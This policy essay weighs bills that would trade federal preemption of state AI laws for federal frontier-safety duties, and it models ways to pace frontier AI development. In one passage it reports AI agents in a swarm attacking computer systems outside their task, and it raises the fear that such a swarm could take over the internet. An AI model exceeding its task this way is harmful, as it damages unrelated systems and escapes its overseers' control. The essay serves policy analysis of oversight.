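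Other supporters mainly want to stop states from regulating AI. A commentary in The Washington Times (2024) argued that Congress could claim exclusive power over interstate commerce in AI and then choose not to use it. Frazier and Thierer accept that Congress might later add light rules, such as minimum transparency standards for frontier systems, but call those details "secondary" to taking power away from the states. Frazier's own model bill would bar state regulation of AI development for three years, apart from waivers for individual states, and its stated purposes include no new safety duties for developers. Cruz would go further. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a critic of preemption, his SANDBOX Act would allow the suspension of federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles. Combined with preemption, the act could free developers from both state and federal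 duties.

The White House text belongs mostly with this second group. It advises Congress to rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards" rather than create a new body to regulate AI. It would have national security agencies learn enough to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but would not require developers to test models or disclose risks. The administration may now want more than this. It published the text in March, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what Trump's officials say about AI risk since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

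The groups that campaign for preemption also disagree on this. In late 2025, the R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* suggested that a national law could also deal with model safety and transparency. Four months later, the institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praised Trump's recommendations and attacked Blackburn's bill as a "regulate-first" approach. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accepts that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute".

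OpenAI, Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied for federal rules that would limit state laws, according to a Politico report. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a patchwork of state laws protects large companies from smaller rivals. The large companies may find the paperwork too expensive, or they may object to the duties themselves and expect weaker ones from Congress. Jung quotes Anthropic, by contrast, as wanting any override "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in favour of the states.

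### The objection that no rules would be left

State legislators made the strongest reply to Frazier and Thierer's essay soon after it appeared. In a joint letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues write that the essay offers a false choice. It compares a patchwork of state laws with a coherent national law, but Congress has not passed such a law and may never do so. Without state rules, there would therefore be almost no rules. The ten-year moratorium then before the House, for example, would have blocked twenty states' election deepfake laws without replacing them.

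This objection is weak against the Senate draft, which would replace state duties with federal ones, but much stronger against the White House text. Kraus, who is less hostile to that text than the legislators are, also concludes that it comes nowhere near replacing every state law it would remove, so some problems would get much less attention than they do now.

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, answer that courts and agencies could still hold AI companies to the same rules on deceptive practices, civil rights, defective products and negligence as everyone else. States could also pass new laws as long as they did not single out AI. For example, a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could tighten its rules for all automated loan decisions. Frazier and Thierer add that Congress has overridden state rules before without replacing them, as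 when it stopped states from blocking telecommunications services in 1996 and from imposing special taxes on internet access in 1998.

This is a fair reply for fraud and discrimination, because an AI lender that unlawfully turns someone down wrongs them in the same way a human lender would, and the same law can help in both cases. The reply works badly for frontier models. Negligence law usually starts to matter after somebody has been hurt, whereas California's law is meant to reveal a company's precautions before a disaster. A state also could not easily rewrite that law in terms that don't single out AI, because no ordinary business does anything comparable to training a frontier model.

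The precedents for preemption are also weaker than they look. When Congress stopped states from obstructing telecommunications in 1996, the industry already had a federal regulator. The internet tax law stopped states from taxing web access, which made nobody less safe. The airline law that Bullock discusses didn't make anyone less safe either, since federal inspectors kept checking the planes. Frontier AI has no equivalent inspectors, and the White House advises Congress not to create a new rulemaking body.

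The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* says that a temporary bar on state laws is "not about leaving AI unregulated" but about giving Congress room to write a balanced law. But the bar could make Congress less likely to write one, because companies want a federal law partly to escape the state laws and would have less reason to support it once they had. Three years is also a long time in this field. If the time horizon of AI models doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration, it would double nine times during a three-year bar, to 512 times its original length.

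## The case for trading preemption for strong federal rules

Because the companies want to escape state laws, safety advocates have something to bargain with. Several drafts from 2026 propose an exchange in which the industry and congressional Republicans would get one set of national rules for frontier developers, and safety advocates would get federal duties that no state could impose as effectively. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan defended the idea by arguing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

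The policy writer Dean Ball proposed an early version of this trade in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. As Bullock describes it, Ball wanted Congress to make frontier developers more transparent and, in return, to override state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, AI disclosure and mental health. One problem is that the people who would lose protection, such as tenants whose landlords set rents by algorithm, are not the people who most wanted frontier transparency. The later drafts mostly ask safety advocates to give up state frontier laws in exchange for federal ones.

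### What federal rules could do better

Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes the best case for strong federal rules. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires outside audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of auditors who approve everything.

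California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The federal proposals would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

These are good reasons to want federal rules, but a federal floor without preemption could satisfy all of them. Safety advocates would accept preemption to win support they could not otherwise get, so the value of the trade depends on which federal rules each draft would add and which state laws it would preempt.

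### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, or GAAIA, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Much of it deals with schools, jobs and research. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the part on frontier models covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. CAISI would license these organisations. It would receive $100 million a year for three years and could pay technical experts more than the usual civil-service rates. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

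In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They would keep their general laws, common law and laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the override went beyond safety laws. Roll Call reports that an accompanying document listed a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. GAAIA's closest substitute for the training-data law was a pilot programme to design a template for describing models.

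Both sponsors gave up a lot. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium that offered almost nothing in place of state laws, accepted mandatory audits, and Trahan accepted broad preemption. Bullock calls the result a true compromise that "everyone hates", and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

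The federal half of GAAIA had serious gaps. It gave officials no power to halt a dangerous model. If an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, the company might not have had to act. The draft protected employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law, and California already protects those employees. It would not have protected an engineer who warned the government about work that was dangerous but legal.

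### The July FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override and strengthened the federal powers in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). (Trahan's later revision, which keeps stronger state laws, is a different proposal.)

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

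- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model they release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and regularly send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
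- A very large developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also let a licensed verification organisation assess it continuously and report at least every six months.

The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a lab with almost no sales would escape them however much it spent on research.

FRONTIER would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The first order lasts at most 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final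 order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding of danger.

This section would also benefit the industry, because no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That protection matters a lot to developers after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June without a hearing. An official could still cite some other ground, however.

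The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than GAAIA. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes preemption that matches the functions the act itself performs. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

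This difference could affect the pace of development. In the earlier example, a state makes developers wait 60 days after safety testing before they use a model internally. GAAIA would block that rule for three years because it regulates development. FRONTIER's wording does not clearly block it, because a waiting period is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that the wait conflicts with the federal emergency powers, but the state would have a reasonable chance of keeping the rule.

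FRONTIER would preempt some state rules without replacing them. It would stop states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. A state could not make a smaller developer report the theft of its model, and no federal rule would require it either. The bill's use of the word "new" also leaves its effect on existing state laws unclear. Trahan's office names California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as targets, but a court might decide that duties already in force are not "new" and let them stand.

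### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different trade. Stan reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. If the government blocked a model, the developer could challenge that in federal court.

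Unlike a list of required documents, a duty of care can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. But developers would not know exactly what it required until officials or judges applied it to particular cases. The senators had not settled who would test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The senators also published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the override would cover. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

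Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are close to FRONTIER's. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft much weaker than FRONTIER in other respects. Outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

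To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

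Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved after its experience in June. FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop a model before holding a hearing, so the developer bears the risk of a mistake while the facts are in dispute. Anthropic's draft shifts that risk to the public by requiring the government to win its case first, which could take too long if a model is already attacking computer networks. Congress could fix much of this by allowing a short emergency suspension before the hearing and telling the judge to weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of leaving it running.

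Anthropic's draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws alone, much as FRONTIER would. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder than it is today. The draft's preemption goes well beyond the narrow override Anthropic had said it wanted. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The draft has some advantages over FRONTIER, including rules on company security and on the risks of automating AI research.

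| | GAAIA (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) | Anthropic draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | The same kinds of duty, in three tiers | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Assessments by self-certified evaluators, security rules |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary, with review afterwards | The government, subject to a court challenge | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
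| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, with no published wording | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| When the override ends | Three years after enactment | No end date | Not public | No end date reported |

### How wide the override should be

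LawAI's proposal starts from the history of earlier technologies. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity soon after its invention, Bullock argues, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. Instead, Congress and the states divided the work over decades as they learned which problems were local. Bullock concludes that Congress should override state AI laws in small steps, after deciding how it wants to regulate the subject itself.

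Preemption should cover about the same subjects as the new federal rules. If Congress creates federal transparency duties and whistleblower protections, it can displace the sections of SB 53 on those two subjects, but it should not use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars. Congress can also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airline fares, but Bullock wants that to be a deliberate choice about a narrow and familiar kind of law.

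GAAIA fails this test. It defines development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including choosing what to train it for and deciding whether it is safe to release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. The law concerns the chatbot's behavior with users, but a developer may have to retrain the model to comply, and could then claim that the state is regulating development. A judge would have little guidance, because no existing preemption statute uses GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating". Just Security has published the same complaint about "undue burden" in the White House text.

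FRONTIER comes much closer. Writing about the June draft, Bullock said it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to override only state frontier laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting in return for strong federal versions. Most of the July override fits that description. Congress could fix the rest by limiting the ban on state incident reporting to developers who must report under federal law.

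### When the override should start and end

GAAIA's override would expire after three years, while its main duties on developers would continue. States could then enforce their old laws again or write better ones. An expiry date protects people against rules that turn out to be weak or that technology overtakes. It also gives companies a reason to return to Congress and offer something for an extension. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long and suggests two, noting in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not been public three years earlier. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, time horizons would grow 64-fold in two years and 512-fold in three.

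GAAIA's override of state law is wide but temporary, while FRONTIER's is narrow but has no expiry date. Safety advocates could reasonably accept an override with only one of these limits if the federal rules were strong and certain to arrive. The rules are neither, so Congress should make any override both narrow and temporary.

Neither bill handles the starting date well. If FRONTIER became law on 1 July 2027, states would lose their powers that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 December to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verification organisations, and large developers would not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 1 July 2028. For a year, no law would require the safety frameworks that California requires now. A few federal provisions would apply at once, including the emergency power and the duty to publish a report with each new model.

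The wait for licensed assessments could be much longer. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verification organisation after the department licensed the first one able to do the work. If the department issued that licence in October 2028, developers could wait until October 2029. If it never licensed one, the duty would never begin, and Illinois still could not enforce its own audit rules.

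Congress could prevent this by displacing each state duty only when its federal counterpart is in force. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 set a precedent by letting states regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. Similarly, a state's audit law for frontier AI could continue to apply to a developer until a licensed organisation began assessing that developer. The state law should also revive if the federal assessments stop.

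### A certain loss for an uncertain gain

Critics of these bargains object that states would certainly lose their powers, while the federal protection would depend on officials who might not provide it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued in June that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", Roll Call reports. FRONTIER's timetable shows that the worry is justified. The choice of regulator does too, since Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

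Supporters of a deal can reply that federal expertise takes years to build and that Congress should start before an emergency. Even if Lutnick did little, a later secretary would inherit the legal powers and could use them after a serious incident. States cannot offer the same capacity, because none has comparable experience running complex technical regulation. This reply is strongest if the preemption expires, because people would then lack state protection only while the federal agency was building its expertise.

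FRONTIER also gives states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could receive the reports that developers file and sue those who broke the federal rules, so a neglectful Justice Department could not make the law meaningless. In the earlier sketch, an overriding law beat having no federal law only if the chance of good enforcement was above 43%. Suppose that lawsuits by states raised the neglected law's score from 1 to 3, with a well-enforced law still at 8 and existing state laws at 4. The break-even chance p would then solve

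8p + 3(1 − p) = 4

which gives p = 0.2, or 20%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a law can be worth passing even if good federal enforcement is unlikely, provided somebody else can enforce it.

The states' role has limits. A state attorney general could not license a verification organisation or issue an emergency order, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. States also could not strengthen a weak federal rule by enforcing it.

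FRONTIER's central standard has this weakness. Verification organisations would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a very large risk. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. A company that failed the assessment would have to explain its plans within 14 days, but the bill sets no specific penalty for failing. The Commerce Department might be able to close this gap through its rules on corrective action. Otherwise the government would have to wait until the danger was imminent and use the emergency power.

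The department could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations, those models would fall outside the federal rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them. An expiry date would help, as would letting the department lower the thresholds.

Another argument for accepting an imperfect deal is that waiting may not produce a better one. In *The Night Before Preemption*, written during the fight over the 2025 defence bill, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that delay could stop preemption without winning the rules that safety advocates wanted. He expected that as AI became a bigger political issue, groups concerned with jobs and other harms would gain influence, and the narrow demands of frontier safety would lose priority. The bills of late 2026 count against this prediction because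 they offer stronger frontier rules without preemption. But none of them is law, so Leicht could still be right about what Congress will pass.

An expiry date on preemption would take away some of the certainty that companies want. Delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect would burden them much less, because they would only have to keep following state laws they already follow. If developers mainly want to avoid two sets of rules, they have little reason to refuse this delay. Safety advocates should therefore insist on it before they agree to any preemption, and treat resistance as a sign that the other side expects the federal rules never to take effect.

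## How a federal law could slow frontier development

Even a well-timed bargain over state law would slow frontier development only if the federal duties delayed some step in building the next model. Companies repeat much the same cycle for each generation of models. Researchers run experiments to find better methods, the company trains and tests a new model, staff start using it in their own research, and customers usually get it last. A law can delay any of these steps or reduce the resources that go into them.

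| Legal power | Step that it delays | Likely effect on the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and reporting | None directly | Small, unless officials act on what they learn |
| Release approval | Sale to the public | Small, if the company can keep using the model itself |
| Approval before internal use | The model's first use in research | A delay as long as the review |
| Waiting period | The model's first use in research | A fixed delay in every generation |
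| Limit on computation for research | Experiments and training | Immediate, but weaker as companies buy more chips |
| Limit on capability growth | Training or use of a model above the limit | As large as the limit is strict, if officials can measure capability |
| Required human oversight of AI research | Experiments that AI agents design and run | Grows as AI does more of the work |
| Emergency halt order | Whichever step officials choose | Large for one company, for a short time |
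| Outright ban | Training of every model that it covers | Stops that kind of development in the United States |

### The campaign to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit.

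Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the letter's phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

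He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to do reliably what people intend) would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms of agreement between companies would be legally difficult without government support. A federal speed limit would avoid much of that difficulty, because companies could obey a statute without making a deal with their competitors.

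*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to limit the pace of AI development: input limits, which reduce the resources going into it; safety gates, which companies must pass before they continue; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety law. A government could slow AI down without setting any safety standard, simply to give hospitals, banks and legislators more time to adapt, or it could set strict standards and let companies move as fast as they can while meeting them.

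MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act both come closer to requiring companies to pass safety tests before proceeding than to limiting how fast they develop models, so a company that passed every test in a week would be delayed by a week. Leicht worries that unless someone works out a better method in advance, frightened politicians will choose a blunt one, such as shutting a laboratory or banning new models.

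### Reports, audits and release approval

A company can write most safety reports while it trains its next model, so a reporting duty takes staff time but doesn't necessarily delay development. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Amodei proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Requiring companies to finish the assessment before they start would cause a short delay.

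Reports and audits can also slow development indirectly, by giving officials the evidence they need to use a stronger power or by making executives reluctant to ignore a warning that an outsider will read. Leicht doubts that regular reports can keep up, since a lot can go wrong between quarterly reports. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If capabilities grew at that rate, they would increase by 78% from one quarter to the next.

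Requiring approval before a model is released has a clearer effect on customers than on development. The August essay *America First* makes the general point that releasing new capabilities more slowly need not slow progress inside the companies much. Staff can use an unreleased model to write code, design experiments and generate training data. A delayed release could even speed up their work, because it frees chips the company had set aside for customers.

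*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example that suggests how large that effect could be. An imaginary AI company uses 64% of its computation for research to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. If a blocked release freed a quarter of the customers' share and the company gave it all to that research, researchers would have about 7% more computation.

Lost sales, however, can slow development. A company that cannot sell its best model earns less, and investors may lend it less for the next one. The effect would be greatest if the delay were long and the company had few other products. Release delays also slow companies that copy the leader by training on its models' answers, because they cannot query an unreleased model. A law that governed only releases could therefore slow the followers more than the leader, while the public saw less and less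 of what the leader had developed.

Parekh reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect attempts to misuse them. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but by itself it doesn't prevent the company from improving its models as fast as before. Along with this pause, Anthropic announced other measures that do affect its research.

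### Delaying a model's use in research

The SAFE Act's tests before internal deployment would apply earlier in the cycle. According to Parekh, Amodei similarly wants the government or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases. The delay would depend on the testers' methods and staffing. If they examined saved versions of a model during training, they might need only a few more days at the end, but with too few staff, each new model would have to wait in a queue.

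A waiting period is more predictable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for a federal law. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. The rule would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

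Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. But Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, so the wait could also shrink. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which probably explains why he proposes a wait at least four times as long for a law that would bind them all.

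Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. This exemption makes sense, because the wait would otherwise delay the research it is meant to make time for. But the exemption also weakens the rule, because safety methods often make a model more useful. For example, a technique that makes an agent follow instructions more faithfully over a long task improves safety and also makes the agent a better research assistant.

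The company's other main step was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". At a 3.6-month doubling time, a six-week delay would make the time horizon of Anthropic's models about 23% shorter on any later date than it would have been without the delay. The loss could be smaller, because researchers can keep looking for better training methods during the delay.

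Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability leads, into alignment, security and safeguards. This could slow its capabilities research for longer than the six-week delay if those people stay in their new jobs and the company does not fill their old ones.

A law could also require people to oversee research that AI agents carry out. Parekh describes three stages on the way to recursive self-improvement. At first people design the experiments and AI helps, then AI does most of the work while people supervise, and finally AI designs, trains and tests its successor with nobody involved. He places the industry in the middle stage. Requiring a person to approve each important experiment would stop a company from reaching the final stage.

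The effect on pace would depend on how carefully people had to check proposed experiments. Suppose a company's agents propose 5,000 experiments a week and each of its 50 reviewers can properly judge 40. The company can run 2,000 experiments a week with proper review. It could hire more reviewers, drop the least promising proposals, or spend less than half as long on each proposal as a proper review takes. Cutting review time would cost the company nothing, so a law that required only human approval would soon lead reviewers to approve many experiments with very little scrutiny. Congress would have to specify what a reviewer must understand before approving an experiment, and that standard would become harder to meet as the research became harder for people to follow.

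### A waiting period worked through

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose capabilities double every 3.6 months and each model generation takes 120 days. With no waiting period, capabilities grow about 10-fold in a year. Now suppose the law adds a wait of w days to each generation and no progress at all happens during the wait. The doubling time in months becomes

3.6 × (120 + w) / 120

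A 14-day wait lengthens it to about 4.0 months, and a 75-day wait, halfway between Amodei's 60 and 90, to about 5.9 months.

In practice, some progress does not depend on the newest model. People have ideas, older models keep working, and new chips arrive. Let s be the share of progress that depends on the newest model. Growth over a year is then

2^[(12/3.6) × (1 − s + s × 120/(120 + w))]

| Waiting period | Growth in a year if all progress waits (s = 1) | Growth in a year if half of progress waits (s = 0.5) |
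|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 14 days | 7.9-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 60 days | 4.7-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 75 days | 4.1-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 90 days | 3.7-fold | 6.1-fold |

The share s matters most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. If the pace has doubled, as METR estimates, that 80% means AI accounts for roughly 40% of current progress. Tadepalli puts AI's part of the acceleration below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. That would bring AI's share of progress below a quarter.

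With a share of 40%, the 75-day wait leaves growth at about 7.1-fold a year, and with a share of 25%, at about 8.1-fold. These figures may still overstate the effect, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) also finds better evidence that AI research is becoming automated than that automation is greatly speeding up capabilities. A waiting period would therefore probably slow growth much less today than the 4.1-fold figure suggests. It would slow each year's growth more if AI took over more of the research.

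A wait also slows growth more when generations are shorter. If all progress stopped during a 75-day wait, yearly growth would be 2.8-fold with 60-day generations and 5.8-fold with 240-day generations. Companies could therefore soften the rule's effect by training fewer models and making a bigger jump each time. This incentive is worrying because evaluators would have fewer intermediate models to learn from.

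The example also assumes that the whole wait is extra time. If a company already spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers may use it, a 14-day rule adds nothing. The example assumes a constant underlying growth rate, too. If AI help is making that rate rise, a wait also postpones the next rise, and the effect accumulates. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect restrictions on AI research assistants to have larger effects if AI progress turns out to be explosive. Someone who doubts that progress will be explosive has less reason to oppose the rule, because they would expect it to slow development only slightly.

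### Limits on computation

Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, wrote their proposals for US law within about a week of the open letter and call them tentative. They describe four options, which Congress or the executive branch could adopt roughly in order of difficulty:

- The government temporarily stops companies from improving frontier models at all, for example by making them spend all their computation on serving customers.
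- Companies must spend at least 70% of their computation on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
- Companies may use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Companies must keep the risk of an existential disaster below a monthly ceiling, which outside assessors estimate.

They would pick either the computation shares or the nine-month rule, and treat the pause as a stopgap. The nine-month rule is much stricter than Amodei's wait. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a nine-month-old model has a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the newest model's. Customers would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order, so the public could see a model's abilities before the company used it to build another.

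Larsen and Dean, of the same group, have since developed the idea of shifting computation. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computation for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid run of AI-driven progress, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and they want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

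A formula that Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps to show what a cap would do. It makes software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Cutting research computation from 64% of a company's total to 15%, with labour unchanged, would roughly halve the pace of software progress, multiplying it by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52. The effect would be larger in practice because Larsen and Dean also count the computation that runs a company's AI researchers as research computation, so the cap would reduce labour too.

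The effect would fade as companies bought more chips. A company that doubled its total computation every year would regain its pre-cap level of research computation in a little over two years. Lifland and colleagues consider this a weakness because capping research at a constant share of computation gains most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels. They would rather slow development later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, writing under their forum names (elifland and romeo, 2026), find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research at once and the waiting period becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

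Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computation for safety research would not slow development by itself unless the share was very large. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its computation among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra computation for safety from its customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. To slow development with a smaller minimum, Congress would also have to cap research or protect the customers' share.

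Gan's results also complicate the case for slowing down, because they suggest that a law could prevent much of the danger without changing the pace of development. In the model's main scenario, shifting computation from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result for the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on how readily extra computation produces useful safety knowledge, and Gan's figures for that are assumptions. It is still a good reason to ask what companies would do with the time gained by any proposal.

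A law could instead set an absolute limit on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this scheme given that companies can now get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each problem. A limit on training does not count the computation used for that.

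### Limits on capability and risk

A rule that limited capabilities directly would avoid the problem of more efficient methods, because it would apply to what a model can do, however the company built it. According to Parekh, Amodei's last principle would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. SAFE would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, which could hold back even a company with good safeguards.

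CAISI might, for example, allow capabilities to double only once every six months, which would mean fourfold growth in a year. A company cannot know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so the limit would often work as a waiting period. If a model turned out too capable, the company's staff would be forbidden to use it for a length of time that depended on the size of the jump.

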